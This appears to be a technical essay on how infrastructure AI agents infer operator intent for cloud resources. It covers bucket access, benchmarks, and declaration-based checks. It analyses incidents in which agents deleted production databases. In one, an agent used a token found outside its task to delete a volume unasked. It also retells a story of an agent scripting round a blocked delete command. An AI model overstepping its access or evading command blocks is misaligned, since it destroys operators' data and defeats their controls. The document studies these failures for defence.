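Shah and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the robot knows exactly how its world works, that a programmer has chosen the features in advance, and that only one person has shaped the room. In a cloud account, several teams with different aims have shaped the same resources. Shah and colleagues also point out that preferences inferred from a state mostly favor keeping it, while a task usually requires a change. In the broken images example, an agent might infer from the closed bucket that it should stay closed, but the operator wants the pictures to load. One suggestion in the paper is that the robot tell Alice about such a conflict and ask her.

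Agents now leave things behind too. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 combinations of agent program and model 12 tasks, such as restoring a failed service or setting up a storage cluster, on containers, virtual machines and physical servers. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart, and only 38.9% of those on cleaning up. All 18 combinations left something behind. The benchmark doesn't cover managed cloud services or score intent, and only some tasks include cleanup checks. Still, an agent that infers human choices from the state of a system will increasingly be looking at what earlier agents failed to remove.

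### What a name is worth

An agent can calculate how strongly a clue indicates an intent if it knows how often the clue appears with each possible intent. Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 public buckets, 600 of them intentionally public, and that "assets" appears in the names of half of those 600 and a tenth of the other 400.

| | Intended | Unintended | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name contains "assets" | 300 | 40 | 340 |
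| Name does not | 300 | 360 | 660 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Before looking at the name, the agent should put the probability that public access is intended at 0.6. For marketing-assets it should move to 300/340, or about 0.88. As a formula, this is Bayes' rule:

P(intended | "assets") = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.88

The absence of the word counts too. On this evidence alone, the probability for analytics-staging falls to 300/660, or about 0.45.

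Suppose the agent also finds the comment "serves website images" in the configuration file, and that such comments are again five times as common on intended public buckets as on unintended ones. The effect is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of "intended" divided by the probability of "unintended". The odds start at 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each independent clue of this strength multiplies them by five.

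```
Two independent clues:         1.5 × 5 × 5 = 37.5, a probability of 0.97
Both from the same template:   1.5 × 5 × 1 = 7.5,  a probability of 0.88
```

The second line applies if an engineer copied both the name and the comment from one template. Every bucket made from that template has the comment, whether or not anyone meant the bucket to be public, so the comment adds no evidence beyond the name. An agent that counts both as separate evidence will estimate its error rate at one such bucket in 38, when the actual rate is one in eight or nine.

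A language model doesn't normally calculate how much evidence each clue adds. It reads the name, the comment and perhaps a tag together, and may well treat three texts that agree as three separate confirmations. The change history can help, because if a single commit introduced all three, they should probably count as one. Most real clues are neither fully independent nor exact copies.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. If public access were intended for only 200 of the 1,000 buckets, the same name would raise the probability to 0.56. An operator could estimate the starting figure by counting how many public buckets people kept open and how many they closed in past reviews, leaving out findings that a rule archived automatically.

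### What content scanning adds

Paranj, whose own tool takes a different approach, credits the security products Wiz and Orca with reading the files stored in a bucket and classifying the data, in particular by whether any of it is sensitive. By his account, they combine the result with other facts, such as whether a network path leads to the bucket from the internet and whether the identities that use it have more permissions than they need. They can then rank a public bucket that holds database backups as a more serious problem than one full of marketing images.

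Scanning files is a large improvement on reading access settings. A scanner can tell marketing-assets from customer-exports by their files, without anyone having declared the difference. But the scan can miss a file, the classifier can mislabel one, and the product needs permission to read everything it evaluates. If an infrastructure agent did its own scanning, it could read customer records even when its task was to fix a website's images.

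The method doesn't work on an empty bucket because there is nothing to classify. The right access setting depends on what people plan to store there, which a scanner can't detect. This happens routinely, since engineers usually decide on a bucket's access when they create it, before the first upload.

A bucket with mixed contents causes a different problem. Suppose analytics-staging holds 9,998 chart images and two spreadsheets of customer addresses. A scanner that sampled one file in a hundred at random would miss both spreadsheets about 98% of the time. A scanner that read every file would find them, but the files' contents still wouldn't show whether the bucket is a public image store with two files in the wrong place or a private working area that someone opened by mistake. The right fix is to move the two files in the first case and to close the bucket to the public in the second.

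### Scoring infrastructure code against intent

Most available measurements of model performance are for a related task, turning a written request into infrastructure code. They are useful here when they score whether the code matches the user's intent separately from whether it deploys and whether it is secure.

In an early study, *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on 153 tasks they collected for CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool. On the first attempt, between 21% and 30% of the results deployed. With up to 25 rounds of feedback, some of it from a human engineer, every model exceeded 90%. To assess whether the results matched the user's intent, a cloud engineer listed the resources and settings that 51 of the tasks required. On average, 58.8% of the results had all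 the required resources, 40.5% had all the required settings, and 25.2% had both. Only 8.4% met the strictest security measure.

Those models are now well out of date, and so are the ones tested in *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026). The paper appeared in June 2026, but the best of its 20 models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 34 of 100 edits to existing AWS code. Its tests check the request as a whole, so the results don't distinguish a misunderstood request from a programming error.

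*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) is the closest successor to the work of Zhang and colleagues. It has 186 Terraform tasks for AWS, each with a plain-language request and machine-checkable rules that express what the request was meant to achieve. The generated code goes through three checks in order: whether it is valid, whether Terraform can produce a plan from it, and whether the plan satisfies the rules.

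| Model and help given | Invalid | No plan | Plan misses intent | Passes all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no help | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4, no help | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 |
| GPT-4o, up to three retries with feedback from the checks | 8 | 7 | 14 | 157 |
| GPT-4o, retries and the text of the intent rules | 1 | 9 | 3 | 173 |

GPT-5.4 passed 62% of tasks and GPT-4o passed 41%, but nearly all of the gain came from writing valid code. Of the configurations that reached the intent check, 18 of 95 failed it for GPT-4o and 28 of 144 for GPT-5.4, about 19% for each. More capable code generation therefore doesn't automatically reduce intent failures. GPT-5.4 may still be better at understanding requests, because it probably got further on harder tasks.

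The last two rows suggest why. Once the model could read the rules, its intent failures fell from 14 to 3, and Jouini concludes that 79% of the original failures came from missing information. Showing a model the rules it will be graded on is a lot of help, and Jouini tried it only with GPT-4o. Even so, retries had already fixed most of the invalid code, while many of the intent failures went away only once the model had the missing text.

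Passing one kind of check is also weak evidence of passing the others. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), which tested seven models on 17 AWS scenarios, found that valid code, a working plan and good security are partly independent, and none reliably predicts the others. In *TerraProbe* (2026), a small Gemini model repaired Terraform files that a security scanner had flagged. It removed the flagged problem in 83.3% of cases, but only 10.4% of the repaired files passed the full scan. Neither study measured whether the code matched the user's intent.

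In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) removed the files that describe how to deploy three small applications, then had GPT Codex 5.3 write new ones from the remaining code. The model worked out which services each application needed, which ports they used and how they depended on each other. All three applications ran and answered test requests, one of them after a version correction.

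The model missed restrictions on access. In two of the applications, the developers had kept the backend internal, but the model opened its port to the host machine. In all three, it put every service on one shared network. Grynets and colleagues explain that source code can show that service A connects to service B, but it usually can't show that service C must never reach A. The program runs equally well whether or not that connection is blocked. They class the choice between public and internal as "intent-only" knowledge, which somebody has to state.

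The researchers used only three applications and treated the developers' own files as the measure of intent. They also didn't tell the model whether it was writing for development or production, and an open port may be fine on a developer's laptop. That omission fits their explanation, though, because the environment's purpose was one of the facts missing from the code.

### Better models and unrecorded facts

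These problems could plausibly be temporary. Some failures in early experiments came from limits that no longer apply in the same way, such as the state file that was too large for Yang and colleagues' Terraform agent. An agent can also find much of the seemingly missing context by investigating its surroundings. In *AURA* (2026), an assistant built on a small model answered 100 questions that each concealed an unstated need. A version that answered only the literal question scored 0.22 out of 1 for meeting that need. A version that could also investigate its surroundings scored 0.73, and adding explicit inference of the user's intention raised the score only to 0.80.

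In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested the same ability on 205 requests of the kind people make to a phone. A user who asks an agent to "Delete old documents to free up space", for instance, wants to keep active projects and files that have no backup, but doesn't say so. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. That figure understates how models do on everyday requests, because the researchers discarded every scenario that all the models passed. Newer models may well score much higher, and the design allows a perfect score, since reviewers made sure that an agent could discover each requirement by exploring.

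That guarantee is also why the benchmark can't settle the question for infrastructure. *TestJack* distinguishes everything a task's author intends but leaves unsaid from the smaller part that a reader can infer. A better model can recover more of that smaller part, but it can't recover a launch date that isn't written anywhere the agent can read.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We may be flying blind’*, reports that Amazon scientists found that agents that reason for too long without checking their environment form assumptions about its state that drift away from reality. *TestJack* notes that coding agents may also recognize an unstated requirement and still skip it, because their training didn't reward behavior that no test checked and their instructions often call for minimal changes.

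Nobody seems to have measured how many decisions about live infrastructure depend on facts that people know but haven't written down. Jouini's 11 repaired failures and the two exposed backends suggest that the number isn't negligible, but both come from artificial tasks. The share will fall if companies record more of their decisions and let agents search them. A better model will also start from better estimates, because it has learned more about how companies typically use buckets with names like analytics-staging. But it can't find out how a particular company uses its bucket if nobody wrote that down. It can still search the change history for the name of the engineer who opened the bucket, who may remember why.

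## Telling a misread intention from an excessive permission

An agent's wrong guess about a resource does damage only if the agent's credential lets it act on that guess. After an incident, some people blame the guess and others blame the credential. The diagnosis affects the fix, because a clearer request might prevent the next wrong guess but would leave the credential as powerful as before. Four questions help identify what went wrong.

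- Did the operator request the action? An agent can understand the goal and still choose a means that nobody asked for.
- Did the agent hold a false belief about the system? In practice, this asks whether its plan depended on something untrue, such as a test database being separate from the live one.
- Did its credential allow more than the task needed? The comparison is with this one task, not with everything the operator might do in a year.
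- Would a preview or confirmation have exposed the error? It could do so only by showing the mistaken fact, before the action ran, to somebody who would recognize the mistake.

An incident can involve a misread request, a mistake about the system, an excessive permission, or any combination of these. Suppose an operator asks an agent to delete a test database, and a wrong label leads it to delete the live one. The agent understood the request but was wrong about which database it was deleting. If the operator instead asks it to cut costs and it deletes a database that it has correctly identified as live, it has misread the request. A credential that couldn't delete the live database would have prevented both losses.

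### The deleted volume at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. It ran on Railway, a cloud platform, with a staging environment for testing changes and a production environment that served its customers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database on 24 April 2026.

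In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files on Railway. It needed an API token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single API call then deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds.

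Nobody appears to have asked for the deletion. Crane writes that the agent acted on its own initiative. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and agrees that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". Neither quotes the task prompt, so the task could have included some milder clean-up in staging. But a request to clean up staging wouldn't have justified deleting customers' reservations.

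The agent seems to have been wrong about the system. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It is less clear how the guess failed. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* uses the term "volume instance" for a volume in one specific environment, which suggests that one volume can have instances in several environments. If PocketOS's two environments shared a volume, the agent could have picked the volume that staging used and still have destroyed production data. But Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance* describes each environment as having its own volumes. If that was true of PocketOS in April, the agent had the wrong volume's identifier. Crane and Abdelwahab don't say which happened.

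The token was far too powerful for the task. Crane had created it to add and remove custom web domains, but it could also delete any volume in the account. He writes that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab counters that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious.

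Crane and Abdelwahab contradict each other about environments, and Abdelwahab is more specific. Crane's complaint about operations largely holds because, apart from a sign-in method for third-party apps, the kinds of access Abdelwahab lists differ in where a token works, not in what it can do there. PocketOS presumably managed domains for its live service, so even a token limited to the production environment might have been able to delete the production volume.

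A preview would probably have helped if it had shown that the volume held production data, since that contradicts the belief the agent reported. Railway already had safeguards in its dashboard, but the agent used the API. The dashboard collects changes for review before they take effect, and volumes deleted there were recoverable for 48 hours. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. Deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

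Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. This is reasonable, because an agent that mistook the volume for a test copy could well have answered yes to "are you sure?".

Press reports disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover the data from recent months. That matches Crane's first account, written when he had restored a three-month-old backup and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover more. But Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Monday, three days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his post and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again.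 The later statements are more credible because they come from the two companies involved, although only Railway says that "all" the data was recovered.

### What the agent's explanation can establish

Much of the coverage treats the agent's explanation as a confession. Crane asked why it deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation and should have asked first. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to treat some details skeptically because the chatbot reported them itself.

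An investigator can check parts of such an explanation against other records. The conversation log shows whether anyone asked for a deletion, and the provider's log should show which call arrived and when. Crane checked the rules that the agent claimed to have broken and writes that they are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules.

The agent's explanation is much weaker evidence of why it acted. A language model writes its explanation after the event, working from a conversation that by then includes the command, its result and a question from an unhappy founder. The model can produce a sensible story about a guess from this material whether or not any such guess influenced the deletion.

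"I guessed" is therefore a hypothesis that can be tested. Reasoning the agent wrote before the call might refer to the volume as the staging one. An engineer could also rerun the task many times in a disposable copy, with a tool result stating that the volume serves production. If the agent then stopped deleting the volume, the false belief probably mattered, but if it still deleted it, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. Crane's account includes neither test, so for PocketOS the answer about false belief is less certain than the answer about the token, which Railway confirms.

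The agent's explanation also overstates how clearly the rules applied. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands to git, the program that stores a project's code history, unless the user explicitly requests them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. Most engineers would see that the reason for the rule covers databases too, and the agent argues this in its explanation. But it gave that explanation after the deletion, when Crane asked, so the argument doesn't show that the agent reasoned this way beforehand.

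### The replaced state file at DataTalks.Club

Two months earlier, on 26 February 2026, a different agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, deleted a live system while the operator watched. The system was the infrastructure behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which Alexey Grigorev runs to teach data engineering and machine learning, and it included a database with two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describe the steps.

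1. Grigorev wanted to add a new website to the Terraform setup that ran the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, and he overruled it.
2. He was working on a new laptop and had left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and planned about a hundred new resources. He had expected five or six.
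3. He had set the agent to skip permission prompts, so it began applying the plan while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it, but by then it had created some duplicates.
4. He told the agent to delete only the new resources, to leave production alone and to show him the list first.
5. Meanwhile he fetched the old state file in an archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
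6. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one and proposed Terraform's destroy command, which removes everything that the state file lists. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The state file now listed the real course platform.

Grigorev had asked for a deletion and accepted this command, but he had also explicitly ruled out its result. That makes it hard to call the incident a misread intention. He and the agent had the same goal, but the plan they agreed on depended on the false belief that the state file still described the duplicates, as it had earlier that evening. The agent argued that Terraform should remove the duplicates because it had created them, which would have been sound if nobody had replaced the file.

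Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but it alone would not have made the destroy command delete production, because the new state file would have listed only what Terraform had just created. Production was deleted because the original state file was restored before the destroy command ran.

The agent's access was too broad for removing a few duplicates. Grigorev kept development and production in one Terraform state, and the agent could change everything in it. He now thinks the real problem was that his process let the agent reach production at all. A narrower credential would have taken some work to set up, since the duplicates were minutes old and were in the same cloud account as the originals.

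A preview would almost certainly have exposed the error. The list of resources to destroy would have included the course platform's database and load balancers, and Grigorev knew that project well enough to recognize them. An unexpected list had already alerted him earlier that evening, though the agent didn't wait for him to finish reading it. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands, and now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

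As far as he could see, deleting the database had also deleted its automatic backups. AWS still held a copy that didn't appear in his console, and restored it 24 hours later. Crane's provider also recovered the data from a copy that Crane couldn't reach.

### Permissions or judgment

Many commentators on PocketOS blame permissions and governance. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, head of the software company Keeper Security, calls the deletion "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". A commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal and business analysis, lists four failures, all in the controls around the agent: an overpowered token, no confirmation step, backups stored with the data, and no rule that a person must approve irreversible commands.

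The Mondaq piece also wrongly calls the delete command unauthenticated. The agent sent a valid token, and Railway's API accepted it. Railway's identity check worked as designed, but the identity had excessive permissions.

Others stress what the agent did with the access it found. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* points out that the agent looked for a fix on its own instead of stopping to ask. The facts also support this reading, since the token had caused no deletions while it sat in that file, and the agent had to go outside its task to find it. PocketOS's written rules didn't prevent the deletion.

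These explanations are compatible because the loss required both. For any harmful action of this kind,

P(loss) = P(attempt) × P(allowed, if attempted) × P(nobody stops or reverses it, if allowed)

Suppose an agent attempts a wrong deletion in one task out of 10,000, its credentials allow half of those attempts, and people stop or reverse four-fifths of the deletions that go through. The result is one lasting loss in 100,000 tasks. Halving any of the three factors halves the losses, so there is no reason in this calculation to call one of them the real cause. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* makes a related point: "prompts can guide behavior, but permissions decide what damage is possible".

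Responsibility for the loss is a separate question. Grigorev accepts responsibility and says he doesn't blame Claude for running a command he had approved. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part. An operator can be responsible for a loss even if a safer default at the provider would have prevented it.

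The permissions side has the better argument about what an operator should fix first. An operator can remove a credential's power to delete production volumes and then check that it is gone, but nobody can check in the same way that an agent will never attempt the deletion. The agent that deleted Crane's volume was already running on what he calls the flagship model.

Blocking individual commands is a weaker measure than limiting what an agent can reach. Grigorev recalls a social media post about an agent that couldn't run a particular delete command, so it wrote a script that did the same thing. The story is secondhand, but it illustrates why he prefers to limit access.

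Limiting permissions can't prevent all damage, however, because some tasks require permission to do something dangerous. Grigorev's agent had to be able to delete something, and an agent that repairs a website's images may have to open a bucket. Operators can narrow the permission to the task, but within those limits the outcome still depends on whether the agent has its facts right.

### When the mistake exposes data

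ITPro reports that a breach at Meta in March 2026 exposed sensitive user data to employees who weren't authorized to see it, after a software engineer followed an agent's advice without question. ITPro attributes the breach to human error. A narrower credential for the agent would not have helped, since the agent only gave advice and the engineer acted on it.

Exposure is harder to notice than deletion and harder to reverse. Grigorev found out about the deletion quickly because his website stopped loading. When an agent wrongly makes a bucket public to fix missing images, the images appear and the task looks finished. And although AWS and Railway could restore deleted data, making the bucket private again doesn't retrieve the copies strangers have already made.

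The four questions can also give less clear-cut answers. Suppose the agent in the broken-image example makes the new site's bucket public, and the bucket also contains a spreadsheet of customer addresses. The operator's "please fix this" arguably covered the change, but the agent wrongly believed that the bucket held only images. Its credential may have covered all forty of the company's buckets, but a credential limited to this one would have permitted the same mistake.

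An ordinary preview would not have caught the error either. At DataTalks.Club, the list of resources would have included a database that obviously should not be there, but here the operator would see only the access changes they expected. The preview would expose the error only if it also showed what the bucket contained or what it was for.

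## Declaring what a resource is for and checking it

A preview can show what a bucket is for only if somebody has recorded it. A declaration is such a record, in which an accountable person states what a resource is for in a form that a program can check. An operator can derive constraints from the declaration (checkable rules such as "a bucket holding personal data must not be public") and test an agent's changes against them.

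This scheme comes from 2026 blog posts by Bala Paranj, who develops Stave, an open-source tool that implements it. In them, he argues for the scheme but doesn't measure how well it works in a real company. An operator could also build it with other tools. Paranj concedes in *The Next Generation Platform Won't Track Configurations. It'll Track Why They Matter* that Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose program for checking configurations against written rules, can express the same kind of constraint.

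### From a purpose to a check

Paranj distinguishes the intent behind a bucket (such as storing personal data), the constraint that follows from it, and the verification that the constraint holds. A person has to supply the intent, but a program can check the constraint without knowing why it exists. In practice this takes six steps.

1. The operator chooses a small vocabulary of purposes. For storage, "public", "internal" and "pii" (personal data) may be enough. If two labels would lead to the same constraints, one of them is unnecessary.
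2. The operator names the people who may declare a purpose, normally the resource owners.
3. Each resource owner attaches a declaration to the resource, for example as a tag.
4. The security team writes down which constraints follow from each label.
5. The deployment pipeline tests every proposed change and stops any that would break a constraint.
6. A scheduled job repeats the test on the live system, to catch changes that people or agents made outside the pipeline.

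Resource owners usually know what their files are, even if they don't know how S3 combines its policies. Paranj uses this to answer the objection that an engineer who misconfigures buckets will also mislabel them. The answer is fair if the company can find the right person. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an organization where nobody used the standard owner and team tags. The researchers built a system of agents that works out likely owners from tickets, code history, audit logs and staff directories. On 100 AWS resources it reached 92.1% weighted recall, against 54.8% for a general-purpose agent with no knowledge of the organization. This measure gives more weight to people with a strong tie to the resource, and it counts only owners that at least one of the two systems found. The researchers work for a security vendor and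 tested only one organization. Such a system could probably name somebody to ask about analytics-staging, but that person would still have to explain what the bucket is for.

A tag has little room for a reason, so the operator may want a fuller record in version control as well:

```
bucket:       marketing-assets
label:        public
reason:       images for the company website
declared by:  web team lead
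declared on:  2026-10-01
review by:    2027-10-01
```

One label can stand for many constraints. In Paranj's example, "Sensitivity: High" leads to 12, including no public access, encryption of stored files and access logging. The security team writes this mapping once, and it covers every resource with that label. But if somebody changes "High" to "Low", all 12 constraints may stop applying at once, even though the edit looks like a small text correction.

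The constraints need to test effective access, meaning who can actually reach the bucket after S3 has combined every policy and block. Paranj, in *Your Resource Tags Are Safety Invariants. You Just Haven't Enforced Them Yet*, gives a sample rule for finding sensitive buckets with public access, but the rule tests whether BlockPublicAcls is off. That setting only rejects new public access control lists. The rule would miss a bucket that a policy had opened while the setting was on, and it would flag a private bucket where the setting was off. The sample in his other post is better:

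```
asset.tags.Sensitivity == "High" && asset.public_access == true
```

Here a separate program, the collector, has already worked out whether the bucket is effectively public. Paranj acknowledges that a collector can become outdated. If AWS introduces a new way to share files and the collector doesn't look for it, a bucket can pass even though outsiders can read it.

The pipeline also checks only the changes that go through it. AWS has observed that agents tend to choose typed commands over infrastructure as code, so an agent could open a bucket without the pipeline running. The provider could reject the call instead. Paranj suggests using a service control policy, an organization-wide limit on what AWS accounts may do, to reject new bucket policies on any bucket tagged as highly sensitive. This rule would be blunt. It would check the operation and the tag but not the new policy's effect,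 so it would also reject an edit that made the bucket more private.

The scheduled recheck is less disruptive, but it finds a leak only after the bucket has opened. If the job runs daily and changes happen at random times, a leak goes undetected for 12 hours on average. Stave does this kind of check on snapshots, which are saved copies of the configuration that another program collects. It can also compare snapshots from different times to report how long a bucket has been unsafe.

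Google started developing two similar systems, Prodspec and Annealing, around 2015. According to an article from USENIX, a computing association, they repeatedly compare a service's intended state with its state in production and correct differences when it is safe. The intended state includes which jobs to run and how to set up load balancing, so it is closer to configuration than to a statement of what the data is for.

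### Three buckets and three outcomes

Paranj's central rule is that every public resource must have a declaration that it may be public. Checking a bucket against this rule requires knowing its label and its effective access.

| Label | Open to the public | Closed to the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| public | Pass | Pass |
| internal or pii | Contradiction | Pass |
| none | Undeclared | Pass |

All three example buckets are open. Marketing-assets has the label "public", so it passes without an alert. Customer-exports has the label "pii", which contradicts its access settings. Either the settings or the label must be wrong, and Paranj leaves the resource owner to decide which to change. In this case the owner should close the bucket.

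The analytics-staging bucket has no label. Paranj calls this a "governance gap" and distinguishes it from a contradiction, because the bucket may be fine. The remedy is to find somebody who can classify the bucket, since closing it immediately could break whatever depends on it.

The rule doesn't require labels on private buckets, so a company with a thousand of them can adopt it without labeling them all first. If an agent later proposes to make an unlabeled bucket public, the pipeline blocks the change until somebody declares what the bucket is for. That is a good time to ask, because the person who wants the change is still available. Other constraints, such as encryption for sensitive data, do require labels on private buckets.

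### Permission to expose and a reason to expose

A bucket labeled "public" passes the check whether it is open or closed, because the label allows public access to the files but doesn't require it.

Suppose the new site's bucket is labeled "public" but its images still return "access denied". The label, if correct, means that the files are harmless. The agent still doesn't know whether the site has launched, or whether the company prefers to keep its buckets closed and serve images through CloudFront. An agent that treated "public" as an instruction would open every closed bucket in the account with that label, including those already served safely through a content delivery network.

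The rule doesn't catch the opposite mistake either. If an agent blocks public access to marketing-assets, the website loses its images but the bucket still passes. The bucket was supposed to let visitors see the images and keep outsiders from reading personal data, but Paranj's rule covers only the second requirement. He limits his scheme to states that must never occur, because he thinks a complete description of what a system should do is about as complex as the system itself.

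An operator who wants to protect the first part needs a separate declaration, for example that visitors to the company's website must be able to load these images. A program could check this by fetching an image from outside the account. The declaration states only the goal, so either an open bucket or a content delivery network would satisfy it.

### A worked example with sixty buckets

Suppose a company has 60 public buckets, of which 40 are labeled "public", 5 have another label and 15 have no label. These figures and the error rates below are assumed for illustration.

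Declarations let 40 of the 60 buckets pass, so somebody has to consider only the other 20. The 5 that contradict their declarations should come first, because somebody has already stated that outsiders shouldn't see their contents. The other 15 need an owner and a label.

If 5% of the 40 "public" labels are wrong, two buckets are exposed and the check doesn't flag them. A person who reviewed all 60 buckets might have noticed those two, but under the new scheme nobody looks at them unless the company runs some other check. If 15% of the labels were wrong, six buckets would be exposed and the report would look the same.

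The 15 unlabeled buckets could add to the problem. An engineer can clear them from the list by typing "public" 15 times, which is much quicker than finding out what they hold. If three of them are leaks, the number of silent exposures rises from two to five, but the company would appear to have made progress because the list of buckets that need attention shrinks from 20 to 5.

### Exceptions and instructions that operators already have

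Many operators already record something about intended access, usually to silence a warning. These records differ in who can write them, whether software enforces them and when they expire.

Archiving a finding in Access Analyzer records that somebody considered the access intended, and an archive rule archives matching findings automatically. AWS's *Archive rules* explains how to write one, which requires administrator access if the analyzer covers a whole organization. The rule only takes matching findings off the active list and doesn't change access to the bucket. According to AWS's *CreateArchiveRule*, the request to create a rule contains a name, a filter and a token but no expiry date, so the rule lasts until somebody deletes it.

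A broad filter can also archive findings nobody anticipated. A rule for resources whose names contain "assets" would cover marketing-assets today and a bucket created next year called customer-assets-backup. AWS's *New! Streamline existing IAM Access Analyzer findings using archive rules* notes that the console by default suggests a criterion that excludes public access from a new rule. An operator who removes that criterion should probably list each bucket by its full name.

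Engineers who use Checkov, a scanner for infrastructure code, can skip a check by adding a comment next to the resource:

```
#checkov:skip=CKV_AWS_20:The bucket is a public static content host
```

This is close to a declaration because it states a purpose beside the setting. But the reason is optional free text, so Checkov can't check it against anything. Another example on the same page gives the reason as "I don't care about Privilege Escalation :-O". Anyone who can edit the code, including an agent, can add such a comment.

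A skip comment doesn't always mean somebody wanted the setting. Sourcegraph's *Checkov Terraform vulnerability scanning* describes one company's practice, in which a failed check normally blocks a change until the engineer fixes or skips it. Engineers may skip a false alarm or a real problem that would take too long to fix. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, studied suppressed warnings in ordinary program code and found that only a minor proportion were false positives. Many of the rest introduced technical debt, meaning shortcuts that create more work later. Cloud settings may differ, but an agent should read the stated reason before it treats a skipped check as approval.

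These exceptions can also affect later scans. According to the documentation for a Palo Alto Networks scanner, periodic scans no longer flag an issue once an engineer merges an inline suppression for it. Trivy, another scanner, offers a partial remedy. Its *Configuration* shows how to add an expiry date to an ignore comment, after which the warning returns.

Azure's version has the most structure. Azure Policy checks resources against a company's rules, and an exemption excuses a resource from one of them. Microsoft gives the example of a storage account that needs public network access for business reasons. Creating an exemption requires permission to write exemptions and another permission on the rule assignment. The record can include a description, the names of the requester and approver, a ticket number, and an expiry date. After that date, Azure keeps the record but stops applying the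 exemption.

Microsoft sorts exemptions into "mitigated", where an organization meets the rule's purpose in another way, and "waiver", where it mainly accepts a problem for a time. A website's image store doesn't fit either description well, because its public access is neither a problem nor temporary. It would probably be classed as a waiver, and Microsoft's *Policy waiver exemptions must expire* recommends an expiry date for every waiver. Somebody would have to renew the exemption regularly, which takes a few minutes and makes a person look at the image store again.

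Operators can also write to the agent directly, in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md that the agent reads when it starts. According to Anthropic, Claude treats these files as "context, not enforced configuration". For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call and can block it. Entries in the file have no expiry date, and if two conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Claude Code also removes HTML comments that stand on their own lines before the model sees the file, so colleagues could read a warning about customer-exports in such a comment, but the agent would not see it.

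| Record | Who can write it | What software enforces | When it lapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS archive rule | An administrator of the analyzer | Hides matching findings, with no effect on access | When somebody edits or deletes it |
| Checkov skip comment | Anyone who can edit the code | Skips the check | When somebody deletes it |
| Trivy ignore comment | Anyone who can edit the code | Skips the check | On an optional date |
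| Azure exemption | Someone with two separate permissions | Excuses the resource from a rule | On an optional date |
| Agent instruction file | Developers, administrators or the agent | Nothing | When somebody edits it |
| Declaration under Paranj's scheme | People the operator names | Checks access against the label | On a date, if the operator adds one |

Few instruction files seem to contain much about security. Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 of them and found that 14.8% covered security and 75.9% covered test procedures. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a separate study of 12,110 rule files for the coding agent Cursor, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. These files come from software projects in general, so they don't show how teams that run live infrastructure write their instruction files. An operator could still use an instruction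 file to tell the agent where the declarations are and what each label means, and leave enforcement to the pipeline.

### False, missing and stale declarations

The pipeline can require a label to be present. Stave has a built-in check for S3 buckets without a data-classification tag, and Paranj suggests requiring a sensitivity tag on every bucket in a production account. But a rule that rejects empty labels gives a busy engineer a reason to enter any permitted value. It would help to allow "unknown" as a value and treat it as undeclared, so that an engineer who doesn't know can say so.

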